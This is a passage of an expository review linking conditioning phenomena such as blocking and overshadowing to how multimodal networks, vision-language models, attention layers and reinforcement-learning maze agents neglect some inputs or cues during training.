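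A network trained on a single modality learns nearly everything it can, and almost all of its errors come from examples where the feature is faint. A network trained on both modalities also reaches zero errors on the training set, but for each class only one modality's encoder learns the feature, while the other stays close to its random starting state. The joint network's error rate is then approximately an average of the two single-modality error rates, weighted by how often each modality's feature is learned. If the single-modality networks fail on 2% and 6% of examples, and the joint network learns the stronger modality's feature for 70% of classes, it fails on about 3.2% of examples. This average can't be lower than the better single-modality network's error rate, so adding the second modality doesn't help. A network that used both modalities well would fail mainly when both features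 were faint.

The theorem guarantees only that the losing encoder, tested alone, has an error rate of at least 1/K. Huang and colleagues call this almost random guessing, but guessing among K classes produces an error rate of 1 − 1/K. With 100 classes, the guaranteed minimum is 1%, while guessing gives 99%. The bound is still well above the error of an encoder trained alone, and the proof shows that an encoder loses class by class. A network could therefore neglect images for some answers and text for others, which an average score for each modality would hide.

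The random starting weights, as well as salience, can decide which modality wins. Early in training, the strength with which each encoder represents a feature grows at a rate proportional to its current value raised to a power of at least two. Suppose the power is two and the encoders start at 0.011 and 0.010. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached only about 0.1, so a 10% lead has become tenfold. After that, the loss falls and both encoders learn more slowly. Even a modality with a much fainter signal therefore has some chance of winning. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) builds on this by training each encoder separately first, so that the starting point no longer depends on chance.

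The experiments fit the theory reasonably well. In a test on classifying items from pictures and text, the text-only network beat the joint one. When Huang and colleagues tested the jointly trained image encoder by itself, it got nothing right in some classes, such as "fabric", that an image-only network could partly recognise. This suggests that the joint network never learned the cue, rather than learning it and then failing to use it.

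More recent systems show the same problem. *SiMO* (2026) reports that a detector trained jointly on camera images and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, did worse than one trained on LiDAR alone. The paper argues that the LiDAR branch learns faster and dominates because LiDAR gives three-dimensional positions directly, whereas a network has to infer them from flat images. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) studies networks that combine text and images attached to the nodes of a graph, and derives an upper limit on the gradient that reaches the weaker encoder. The limit is proportional to the remaining joint error, so it shrinks as the text branch solves the task.

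*SiMO* describes such competition as largely inevitable when developers train the branches together in the usual way. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), joint training still beat all six ways of training on language, image understanding and image generation one after another, at least on visual tasks. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) found that the dominant modality could switch when transformers learned both modalities from scratch, partly because one modality's tokens were next to the labels in the sequence.

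### Where the two inputs meet

Late fusion makes competition worse. We can see why in a deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but no nonlinear units. With two layers and late fusion, the output is a₂a₁x_A + b₂b₁x_B. Gradient descent changes b₁ in proportion to b₂c_B and b₂ in proportion to b₁c_B, where c_B measures how strongly input B still varies with the error. Each weight grows slowly while the other is small, so B's path grows exponentially from a small start, at a rate set by c_B.

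Suppose both inputs have a variance of 1, with c_A at 1 and c_B at 0.8. The network learns A first. If the inputs are uncorrelated, c_B stays at 0.8 after the network learns A, and B takes 1.25 times as long to learn as A. If their correlation is 0.7, learning A removes most of the error that B could have corrected, so c_B drops to 0.1 and B takes three times as long as A. In general, for very small starting weights, the ratio of B's learning time to A's is 1 + (c_A − c_B)/c_B′, where c_B′ is the value of c_B after the network has learned A. At a correlation of 0.8, c_B′ is zero, so B is redundant and the network never learns it.

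A unimodal phase is the period in which the network uses only one input. It disappears if the inputs are combined in the first layer, because they then share all the later weights. As learning from A enlarges those weights, the gradient on B's own weight grows too, and the network learns both inputs together. Combining the inputs at a deeper layer lengthens the phase, because B then has more layers of its own, and each learns slowly while the others' weights are small.

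The delay is usually temporary, but it can become permanent when the network has enough weights to fit every training example, noise included, from A alone. Training error then reaches zero during the unimodal phase, so no error remains to drive learning about B, and the network does worse on new examples. The same pattern appears in some nonlinear networks.

The shared layers of a fusion network can also cause it to neglect a modality. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes this neglect to single neurons that carry features from several modalities, and to networks' tendency to find solutions with few independent dimensions. If this is right, mixing interferes with a modality's information after the encoder has extracted it, so a network can neglect an input even when its encoder works well.

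### Cues that are easy and cues that are informative

In the linear example, the network does not necessarily learn the more useful input first. Doubling the numerical scale of an input doubles its c without adding any information. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

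The researchers built artificial datasets in which they could vary a cue's accuracy and its availability independently. One cue always predicted the label with 90% accuracy. The other was never more accurate and usually less so, but it was more available because they had multiplied its size. They then compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. This comparison, which the coloured-digit test lacks, separates excessive reliance on a cue from reliance that the data justify.

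Networks with nonlinear hidden units relied too much on the more available cue. When an 85% accurate cue was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on a 90% accurate one. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear models. The linear model in the first table neglected the smaller cue because both cues were perfect predictors. The data therefore did not determine how to divide the weight between them, and the cue learned faster got most of it. When cues are imperfect and sometimes disagree, errors continue to adjust a linear model's weights until each cue has roughly the weight its predictive value justifies.

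A theorem in the same work gives the direction of the bias for very wide networks with one ReLU hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product aμ, where a is the cue's size and μ is half the distance between its two class averages, in standard deviations. Since μ is 1.28 for a cue with 90% accuracy and 1.04 for one with 85%, the network is more sensitive to the less accurate cue if that cue is more than about 24% larger. The theorem is not a guide to the size of the bias. It relies on several approximations, and the difference between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure of sensitivity.

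The pattern also occurs in images. When coloured circles and squares both indicated the class, an 18-layer image network relied more on the shape that covered more pixels, even when its colour was less reliable. In photographs of land birds and water birds, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value warranted. Removing parts of the background, or its colour, improved recognition of birds in unusual surroundings. Lim and colleagues later measured availability in realistic datasets by how closely labels match the directions a network learns fastest. For birds and hair colour, shortcut-based labels were less accurate than the true labels but more available.

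Availability is the closest equivalent of salience in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but it depends on the network as well as the input. A linear classifier could read leg counts from an image encoder's output, so extracting them required no further nonlinear steps, although they might still have been a small part of a large signal.

### How closely this matches overshadowing

All of these results concern overshadowing rather than blocking, because no cue was trained before the others. The controls also fit overshadowing. The grey digits, the sign task without the easy cue and the single-modality networks all measure how well a network learns a cue without its competitor, and none of them varies what the network learned beforehand.

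Gradient starvation closely matches Kamin's suspicion that overshadowing is blocking on a small scale, since the faster cue removes most of the error before the network has learned the slower one. But his strong-shock experiment has no direct counterpart, because a class label has no intensity, and in the linear example a larger step size speeds up learning for both cues without changing each cue's share of the credit.

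Hidden layers make the outcome more extreme. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a cue that learns at one-sixth of its competitor's rate still gains one-seventh of the total strength. In a network where a cue's growth depends on its current strength, the slower cue may stay near its starting value.

Random initial weights add chance that the rule lacks, since it normally starts every cue at zero and salience determines the result. A simple check is to train the same network several times from different random weights. If the neglected modality changes between runs, the data alone can't explain the neglect.

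Cross-entropy also never reaches zero, so the weaker cue always receives some gradient. In the first table, B was still gaining at time 1,000, but each equal gain took about ten times as long as the one before. Over any realistic length of training, the network neglects such a cue nearly as much as one that receives no gradient.

These theorems do not cover typical vision-language models, for two reasons. Training does not start from random weights, and image patches pass through the same language-model layers as the words, so fusion is not late in Huang and colleagues' sense. The image does have private layers, in the encoder and the projector, but the encoder is usually pretrained. In the linear analysis, a path whose weights are already large avoids most of the initial delay. The words and the image still share an error signal because both contribute to the same prediction.

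## Models that learn language first and vision later

Unlike the networks in the previous section, most vision-language models learn from text first and from images later. If blocking occurs in these models, a longer text-only phase should reduce what they later learn from a fixed amount of image data. Several research groups have varied the length of this phase, and their results conflict.

### Introducing images earlier or later

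The most extensive experiments come from *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, an August 2026 study by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford. Most used a model with 2.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) that learned to predict text, caption images and generate images from descriptions. In the timing experiment, every model processed 1 trillion tokens. One trained on all three tasks from the start, while the others first trained on 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of text alone. From then on, half the tokens were text and half came from the image tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on questions about images and tested it on 16 benchmarks.

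The later images were added to training, the worse the models did on almost every visual measure. A longer text-only phase slightly improved their language performance, but the gains levelled off after about 600 billion tokens. However, the model with the longest text-only phase had only 100 billion tokens of image tasks, against 500 billion for the model that had images from the start. This difference could explain the decline in visual performance even if the order of training had no effect.

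A larger experiment, using models with 13.5 billion parameters and a budget of 2 trillion tokens, tried to remove this difference. One model was trained with images throughout, and the other with images only after the first 60% of training, at a higher density so that the totals were equal.

| Accuracy (%) | Images from the start | Images after 60% of training |
|---|---|---|
| General perception | 51.50 | 49.89 |
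| Knowledge | 38.90 | 37.03 |
| Reading text and charts | 25.15 | 26.22 |
| Vision-centric tasks, such as counting | 50.14 | 49.50 |
| Average of the four | 41.42 | 40.66 |
| Language | 52.86 | 51.78 |

With the image data matched, the disadvantage of adding images late shrinks to 0.76 points, and the late model reads text and charts better. Each score comes from a single training run, so chance could account for some of the gap. It is also unclear how the amounts of image data could match, since half of 2 trillion tokens is 1 trillion, but the last 40% of training includes only 800 billion.

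*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot, compares models trained on the same total amount of image data. Image data made up 10% of the tokens throughout training, 20% in the second half or 50% in the last fifth. Scores for visual reasoning were 43.8, 40.7 and 39.0 respectively, and scores for reading text in images were 65.7, 64.1 and 61.5, so introducing images late did some harm. But scores for knowledge tested through text also fell, from 45.5 to 43.1, just as the late model from Meta and Oxford was worse at language. Blocking predicts a deficit only for the cue that arrives second. An abrupt change in the training data could harm both vision and language, and the change is larger when the same images are concentrated in a shorter period.

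Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025), in *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, came closer to Kamin's design by keeping the image phase the same. They took copies of a language model with 1.4 billion parameters at six points in its training, from 0% to 100% of 4.3 trillion tokens. They trained each copy on another 28 billion tokens, 90% text and 10% image captions, and then fine-tuned it on visual questions. Visual scores rose with the amount of earlier text training up to the 80% point, which is the opposite of what blocking predicts. At 100%, the average score was about 2% lower than at 80%. But the learning rate had fallen almost to zero by the end of text training, so the researchers had to raise it again for the fully trained model, and they suggest this may have caused the drop.

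*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) measured how well small models predicted the words of captions. The models first trained on text alone, for different lengths of time, and then on captions alone. Their learning curves coincided, so the earlier text neither helped nor hindered them. The researchers estimated that a token of text improved caption prediction only about 1.3% as much as a token of caption data.

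Liew and colleagues also compared introducing images early and late in training, keeping the total amounts of text and captions fixed. Late introduction gave better caption prediction, with a loss of 0.871 against 0.966 for models with 1 billion parameters. However, the late model finished training on captions alone, which helped it predict captions but badly damaged its language ability. Neither schedule was consistently better on visual benchmarks. Caption loss is also a poor measure of grounding, because a model can reduce it by learning how people usually word captions, without using the picture.

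### Vision laziness

Overall scores can't show whether a model has stopped relying on its images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* therefore looked inside the models for what it calls vision laziness, a tendency to underuse the visual parts of the network and fall back on language. For these measurements, the researchers trained models with 0 to 800 billion tokens of earlier text training on the same further 200 billion tokens, half text and half images. The image task was captioning in one series and generation in the other. This design is much closer to a blocking experiment than the timing experiment was, because the second phase is constant and the model without a text-only phase corresponds to Kamin's main control group.

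Each model had separate feed-forward layers for text and images. These layers process one token at a time, whereas attention, the other main operation in a transformer, lets tokens draw information from one another. The image layers started from random weights in every model, so differences between them could only have arisen after the images arrived. The researchers took four measurements:

- the strength of the image layers' activity, averaged over training;
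- the size of the learned codes for the two special tokens that mark where an image begins and ends;
- the strength of the image layers' activity when the finished model processed an image;
- the share of attention that went to image tokens, from the words in captioning and from other parts of the image in generation.

All four measures fell as the text-only phase grew longer, and attention fell most sharply in the middle and deep layers. The researchers think this happens because a strong language model can solve many visual problems using its knowledge of language, so training puts less pressure on the visual pathway to develop.

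The measurements are consistent with this explanation, but they don't establish it. A weak signal can still determine an answer if later layers respond strongly to it, and producing a word may require information from only a few image patches. A more direct test would replace the image and record how much the answer changes. The scores from the timing experiment don't settle the question either, because the late models in that experiment also had less image data.

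The series on image generation is also hard to explain by blocking. Text-only training can't teach a model to predict the contents of an image, so no earlier cue already predicts the outcome when generation training begins. Yet the image layers were less active after a long text-only phase. A general change in the network would explain this better than blocking.

### Language data that improves vision

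However, the same study also found that adding text to the training data improved visual understanding. The researchers trained new models on 50 billion tokens of image data mixed with 0 to 200 billion tokens of text, which raised the share of language from 0% to 80%. All four categories of visual understanding improved with every increase, and the largest relative gains were in knowledge and in reading text and charts.

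Some improvement is unsurprising, because a model has to understand a question to answer it, and the model without text data had learned language only from captions and fine-tuning. But the added text also improved image generation, even when the model received no description, which is harder to attribute to a better understanding of the question.

The model with the most text had also trained on five times as many tokens in total. Another experiment in the study removed this difference by fixing the total at 1 trillion tokens. As the share of language rose from 10% to 70%, the captioning data shrank from 450 billion to 150 billion tokens, yet the average visual score rose unevenly from 32.7 to 38.1. It fell to 35.8 when language reached 90%. Replacing image data with text therefore made the models better at visual questions, up to a point.

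Keh and colleagues found something similar in shorter training runs. When they started from the language model 80% of the way through its training, increasing the share of captions in the data improved visual scores, except when captions replaced text entirely. When they started from random weights, increasing the share of captions lowered visual scores. Those models trained on only 28 billion tokens before fine-tuning and may not have learned enough language for the captions to be useful.

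A simple competition account can't explain this kind of facilitation. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, training on text can affect learning about the image only through the shared prediction error, which shrinks when the text already predicts the answer. Additional text should therefore impair learning about the image if it is relevant to the answer, and otherwise have no effect.

The rule leaves out the layers that both inputs use. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) analyses a linear network with two layers of weights, in which one input can speed up learning about another. A simplified version of its example has a single output and two uncorrelated inputs, A and B, whose correlations with the output are 3 and 1. The network learns both together, at an initial rate proportional to √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. If A is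 absent, the rate for B is proportional to 1. The network therefore learns B about three times as fast when A is present, because A enlarges the shared weights, as in the earlier networks that combined their inputs in the first layer. With a single layer of weights, A would not change how fast the network learns B.

Facilitation and competition can occur in the same model. Training on text may build layers that help process images, but it may also teach the model answers that make the images less necessary. A benchmark score shows only the net effect, so neither a rise nor a fall in visual scores after more text training shows whether blocking occurred.

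Modalities can also compete for a network's capacity, even when they are not predicting the same outcome. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compared models trained on text and images with models trained on only one of them, using simple data to make the effects easy to see. Training on both made the model worse at each modality when they shared all their layers, but better at each when they shared attention and had separate feed-forward layers. The shared feed-forward layers seem to have lacked the capacity for two different tasks. A larger or more specialised network can relieve this shortage, but it would not stop one cue from making another redundant.

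### Critical learning periods

The clearest evidence that early training can cause lasting neglect comes from experiments that did not involve language. A critical learning period is a stage of development in which a temporary disturbance does permanent damage. For example, a child whose poor vision in one eye goes uncorrected for too long may keep relying on the other eye even after treatment. Kleinman and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks with two inputs.

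In one experiment, researchers cut small photographs into left and right halves and fed each half into its own pathway of an image network. The pathways joined midway, and the network had to name the object in the picture. The two halves were equally informative and equally easy to learn from, so any lasting imbalance between the pathways had to come from the training history.

In the main experiment, the right half was blurred for a first period of varying length. The researchers then removed the blur and trained every network for another 180 passes through the data, so that all of them had the same amount of normal training. To see which half each unit in the final layer depended on, they calculated

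R = (S_L − S_R) / (S_L + S_R)

where S_L is the variance of the unit's output when the left half changes and the right stays the same, and S_R is the reverse. A value near zero means that the unit responds equally to both halves, and a value of 1 or −1 means that it responds to only one.

Without the blur, most units responded about equally to the two halves. After a long enough period of blur, almost all of them responded only to the left half, although the right half had long been clear and contained information that the left did not. Accuracy also fell as the period of blur grew longer, but much less. The left half alone was usually enough to recognise the object, so a test of accuracy would have missed most of the neglect.

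This resembles blocking in that one input is the better predictor in the first phase, both are available in the second, and a control group skips the first phase. The neglected input was also informative, as the light was in Kamin's discrimination test. But Kamin's light was absent from the first phase, whereas the right pathway learned from blurred images during that phase. In an earlier study, Achille, Soatto and a colleague found that temporary blur also does lasting damage to networks with a single input, where no other input can compete. To isolate the effect of competition, the experiment would need another control that receives only the right half, first blurred and then clear.

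Blocking can't explain a second experiment, in which neither half was the better predictor. Both halves were always sharp, but during the first period they came from different photographs, and the networks had to name the object in one of them, chosen at random. The networks still learned to use the two halves without combining them. Some units responded only to the left half and others only to the right, and they stayed that way after the halves matched again.

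The loss of accuracy is greater when the answer depends on combining the inputs. In a third experiment, a transformer had to recognise actions from two video frames, which together show movement that neither shows alone. Mismatching the frames during 20 of the 120 passes through the data reduced final accuracy by up to 20% when done early in training. A transformer that first learned to fill in missing patches of the frames, often with the help of the other frame, was much less sensitive to early mismatches. So the damage depends on what the network is learning to do as well as when the disturbance occurs.

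Kleinman and colleagues conclude that developers should train on all modalities from the outset rather than start with text and add vision later. This goes well beyond what they tested, which was two views of the same kind. The experiments on longer text training also show that it can help a model use images.

### Blocking and the rival explanations

Blocking requires the first cue to predict the outcome before the second arrives. General text training is poor preparation for predicting captions. A language model can supply a caption's grammar, but the words "a photograph of a" don't indicate whether a dog or a bridge comes next. Liew and colleagues estimate that a text token is worth about 1.3% of a caption token, which suggests that text training leaves most of the caption still to be predicted. The image is then far from redundant, and plenty of prediction error remains to drive learning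 about it. Blocking is more likely during fine-tuning on questions, because the wording of a question can be enough to predict the answer.

The models in the vision laziness experiment also differed in how much they were trained. The one with the longest text-only phase had trained on 1 trillion tokens in total and the control on 200 billion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing what text predicts from the effect of longer training. None of these studies includes the fairer control described earlier, a model trained for just as long on unhelpful text.

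Long training may make a network less able to learn new tasks, an effect called loss of plasticity. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on images, however, visual scores kept improving with the length of text training. The model's earlier knowledge suffered instead, because the same change to its weights did more damage after longer training. Loss of plasticity is a possible cause of vision laziness, but it did not stop the model from learning about images in this test.

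A falling learning rate could be a simpler explanation for the same pattern. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which scales the weight updates, during training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* used a cosine schedule and does not say whether the researchers raised the rate again when images arrived. If one curve covered the whole trillion tokens and ended at zero, the rate after 800 billion tokens would be about 10% of its peak and would average about 3% of the peak for the rest of training. Image layers starting from random weights would then have had little chance to develop, whatever the model knew about language.

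Other experiments suggest that the learning rate does not fully explain order effects. In Keh and colleagues' study, the model that started its image phase at the 80% point began with roughly a tenth of the learning rate used at the 20% point, but still had better visual scores. Kleinman and colleagues repeated the blurring experiment with a constant learning rate and found the same lasting neglect.

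Blocking should weaken learning about images mainly where the text already gives the right answer, and leave it close to normal elsewhere. The two rival explanations, a low learning rate and a loss of plasticity, should slow learning about every image, including images that settle questions no text could answer. Researchers could test this by giving one language model both questions its text already answers and questions only images can settle, in the same image phase, and comparing it with a second model whose text training was equally long but contained none of the answers.

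## Conditioning experiments run on neural networks

The studies that varied when a model first receives images lacked a control group with equally long but unhelpful early training. Two studies of small networks include such a group. The first is about associations a network forms while reading a single prompt, with its weights fixed. The second is about agents that learned to seek one object in a maze and then another.

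### An attention rule that matches Rescorla-Wagner

A language model can learn new associations without any training. If a prompt lists invented words with their meanings, the model can later give the meaning of any of them. It does this with its attention layers, which compute three lists of numbers for each token: a key, which works as a label; a value, which is the content stored under that label; and a query, which is used to search the labels of earlier tokens.

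The usual kind, softmax attention, keeps the key and value of every earlier token. It returns an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Linear attention saves memory by keeping a single matrix of fixed size, the state S, which every new token changes. In the simplest version, the layer adds each new pair of key and value to the state. A variant called DeltaNet first looks up what the state already returns for the new key, and stores only the difference:

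S ← S + β kᵀ(v − kS)

Here k is the key, v is the value, and β sets how strongly the layer writes. The product kS is the value that the state already predicts for this key.

*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) shows that this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule under other names. The key is the cue, the value is the outcome, and the state holds the associative strengths. The bracket is the prediction error, and β is the learning rate. If one key represents two cues, kS adds up the predictions from both, so the cues share an error and compete. In the simplest linear attention, v replaces the bracket. A cue then gains the same strength whatever the other cues already predict, so blocking can't occur.

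DeltaNet does not match the psychological rule exactly. It computes a new learning rate, β, for each token, whereas that rule fixes the rate for each cue and outcome. The query used to test a cue can also differ from the key used to store it.

### How much blocking the rule predicts

Qiao's blocking index is 1 minus the ratio of the response to the added cue B after blocking to the response to B in a control. The control has the same number of first-phase trials but uses an irrelevant cue instead of A, much like the control Maes and colleagues used with rodents.

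Let a be the learning rate and p the number of first-phase trials. Each trial with A removes a fraction a of the remaining error, so (1 − a)ᵖ is left when B arrives. In the control, the whole error of 1 is left. The combined trials share out the remaining error in the same way in both cases, so B gains (1 − a)ᵖ times as much as in the control. The blocking index is therefore

1 − (1 − a)ᵖ

With a learning rate of 0.3 and eight first-phase trials, it is 0.942. The formula does not include the number of combined trials. This fits Kamin's finding that blocking survived extra combined trials but weakened after a shorter first phase.

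Many newer layers also multiply the state by a number slightly below 1 before each update. Blocking then fades during the combined trials, because the association with A decays and some error returns, which can strengthen the association with B. If the state keeps 90% of its strength at each step, the index in the same example is 0.71 after one combined trial, 0.36 after eight and 0.16 after sixteen.

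### Blocking in trained networks

These formulas assume that keys do not overlap and that they add together when two cues appear at once. A trained network learns its own keys, which may overlap or fail to add in this way. To test whether blocking still occurs, Qiao trained networks with one or two attention layers to recall random pairs of cues and outcomes from a prompt. Qiao then prompted the trained networks with a conditioning experiment, which their training had never included. It consisted of four trials of A and its outcome, followed by four trials of A and B with the same outcome.

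The main test combined B with another cue, G, which the prompt had paired with a different outcome. The network's answer should be a mixture of the two outcomes if B has gained strength, and closer to G's outcome if A has blocked B.

| Type of attention | Blocking index, one layer | Blocking index, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 0.259 | 0.253 |
| Linear attention without an error term | 0.020 | 0.021 |
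| Softmax attention | 0.006 | 0.007 |

Blocking also grew with the length of the first phase. One first-phase trial produced 66% as much blocking as four trials did, and two produced 90%. The formula predicts 70% and 91% at the learning rates the networks had acquired.

The index is still far below the theoretical value. When calculated from a second measure, the similarity between the network's answer to B alone and the outcome, the index was only 0.084 for DeltaNet, against 0.002 without an error term. Qiao traced the difference by replaying the recorded keys and values. The index had already dropped from 0.96 to 0.47 inside the attention layer, almost entirely because the key for A and B together was not the sum of their separate keys. This is close to Pearce's configural theory.

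Similar cues also blocked each other less. When Qiao made the test cues more alike by raising the overlap between their keys from 0.22 to 0.55, the blocking index in the one-layer networks fell from 0.259 to 0.170. Soto predicted the same trend for animals, although blocking in these networks remained substantial.

Softmax attention shows no blocking because it stores every token's value in full, whether or not earlier tokens predicted it. When B appears alone, its query matches the combined trials, whose stored values contain the outcome. Deeper networks might behave differently, since earlier research found that transformers can carry out steps of gradient descent within a prompt.

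The two kinds of attention therefore differ in whether a neglected cue can be recovered. After blocking in a DeltaNet layer, the state contains little of the association between B and the outcome, so no later query can retrieve much of it. A softmax layer still has the original tokens, but keeping them also makes corrections less effective. When the prompt paired a cue five times with one outcome and then five times with another, DeltaNet retained 6.5% of the first association and softmax attention retained 68%.

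### Backward blocking and attention to cues

Like the original Rescorla-Wagner rule, DeltaNet cannot produce backward blocking, in which later trials with A alone reduce the response to B. In Qiao's calculation, DeltaNet's response to B stays at 0.5. The response rises if the keys of A and B overlap, because training A then also trains B a little.

MesaNet, another kind of linear attention, recalculates at each step the memory that best fits all the pairs so far. Once A alone must predict an outcome of 1, and A and B together must also predict 1, B's contribution has to be zero, so the response to B falls from 0.5 to almost zero. DeltaNet and MesaNet reduce the same squared error, so knowing what a network minimises is not enough to predict which conditioning effects it will show. This part of the study is purely mathematical, and Qiao did not test backward blocking in trained networks.

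Qiao also built a layer based on Pearce and Hall's theory that animals attend to cues with surprising outcomes. The layer records recent errors for each cue, and training determines whether those errors speed up or slow down later learning about that cue. When some cues' outcomes kept changing while others were stable with little noise, training made errors speed up learning. In that condition, the layer was slightly more accurate than DeltaNet in all ten comparisons, by 0.0033 on average. When every cue was stable, training made errors slow learning slightly, which is closer to Mackintosh's theory. The two theories may therefore suit different conditions.

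### Multimodal models with delta-rule layers

Several current multimodal models contain layers of this type. *Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 announcement of a model that takes text, images and video, describes a design based on Gated DeltaNet, which adds forgetting to DeltaNet. The model card lists 45 such layers out of 60. In July 2026, Kimi (2026) introduced Kimi K3, which also takes images and uses a related rule, Kimi Delta Attention. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that 69 of K3's 93 layers use this rule, as do 69 layers in its November successor, K3.1 Pro.

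*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes most clearly how such a model combines text and images. Three of every four layers use Kimi Delta Attention, and their state carries over from words to image patches without a reset. Each update writes only the part of the value that the state did not already predict.

These models therefore have some of what blocking within a prompt requires, but Qiao did not test models of this size. The effect is probably weak, because the layers forget and the remaining layers can still look up earlier tokens directly. Words and image patches also arrive as separate tokens, whereas Qiao's combined trials put both cues into one key. The state predicts a patch's value only to the extent that the patch's key resembles earlier keys. Suppose a word already predicts some value perfectly, and the patch's key overlaps with the word's by 0.22, as the cues' keys did in Qiao's networks.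 If the patch has the same value, the state predicts only 22% of it, leaving an error of 78%. Blocking is more plausible in later layers, where a single token can combine information from the question and the image.

Qiao's comparison covers only this short-term memory. Training a model's weights is a separate, slower process that uses a shared error signal whatever kind of attention the model has. A softmax model that shows no blocking within a prompt could therefore still neglect images because of blocking during training.

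### Maze agents with two successive goals

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. Each agent saw a picture of a small, randomly generated maze containing one object, and received a reward for reaching the object. The twelve objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring).

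The researchers trained one agent on each of 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a second object, which was always red or black. This produced 108 agents, 12 originals and 96 copies.

With one object in each maze, training doesn't show whether an agent is looking for a red thing, a cross or only a red cross. The tests therefore put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. A new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent had 100 attempts at each pair. Brown and Young used the choices to calculate a score for each object, much as chess ratings are calculated from the results of games. They held back some of the pairs, and the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of them. The average score of all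 objects with a given feature shows how much the agent values that feature.

The agents trained on a single goal showed something like overshadowing. Colour and shape were equally good predictors of reward, but an agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red objects. Crosses were the most salient feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least salient.

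The experiment comes closest to blocking when the two goals share a feature. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross. The two-stage agent's preference for red grew instead. Across all the two-stage agents, a new feature in the second goal gained much less value when that goal's other feature had already appeared in the first.

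The comparison agents had the same second goal and just as much training, but their first goal lacked the shared feature. A general loss of plasticity should have affected both groups about equally, so it does not easily explain the difference. Rewards during training often dropped when the goal changed, but they did not drop in some cases where the new goal contained a feature the agent already sought. This suggests a better explanation, that these agents had little reason to learn about the new feature because they were already succeeding.

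The order of the goals also mattered, as order did for Kamin's rats. When the goals shared a feature, agents often valued a cross much less if it belonged to the second goal rather than the first. When the goals shared no feature, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

Unlike in Kamin's design, red was never the only cue in the first phase, because the first goal also had a shape. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, so chance could have affected any single case, though the overall pattern comes from many combinations of goals.

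### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It describes each agent with ten adjustable numbers, w, in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. An object has a value v = φ · Sw, where φ lists the object's features as zeros and ones. The matrix S (not the memory state above) holds the salience of each feature and allows training on one feature to change the value of another. When the object is the only one in the maze, the agent pursues it with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ).

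The model then simulates training. It changes w step by step to make the agent reach its goal more often, with a bonus of weight τ for staying somewhat unpredictable. Each step is proportional to

(1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ

Brown and Young call this method latent policy gradients. They say it strongly resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model and also predicts blocking and overshadowing. The resemblance is easier to see if the first bracket is written as τ(1/τ − v). Here v is the sum of the contributions of all the features present, and 1/τ is its maximum, like λ in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The bracket is therefore a prediction error shared by those features. The middle factor changes the speed of learning but not how credit is divided among the features.

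A simplified calculation assumes that all features are equally salient, training on one does not directly affect another, every value starts at zero, and the maximum is 1. Training continues until the goal's value reaches 1.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
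| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the third row, red starts the second stage with a value of 0.5, so only half the error remains, and half of that goes to red. So the cross ends up with half the value it has in the first two rows.

The diamond keeps its value because it is absent from the second stage, and the rule changes only the values of features that are present. The real agents also kept valuing features of their first goal. In the third row, the old goal, a red diamond, ends with a total of 1.25, while the new goal has 1. If both objects were in the maze, the simplified agent would prefer the old goal. Unequal saliences would not change this, because the old goal's total has already reached the maximum and rises further whenever red gains value.

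For the main comparison of models, Brown and Young added agents trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. Latent policy gradients correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in 87.7% of pairs that were not near-ties. A version based only on the last training stage was correct for 77.3%. The full model also predicted two-stage agents better than the other models did when Brown and Young fitted it only to single-stage agents.

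However, a version that ignored the order of the stages was right in 87.1% of cases, almost as often as the full model. One reason may be that the goals often had nothing in common, as in half of the 96 two-stage agents described above. Another is that cues can also compete when the goals are learned together. In the simplified agent, the red cross would have a value of 0.50 if learned alone, 0.33 if learned at the same time as the red diamond, and 0.25 if learned after it. Most of the loss would therefore come from sharing red with another goal, and the rest from being learned second.

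### Training an agent towards a new aim

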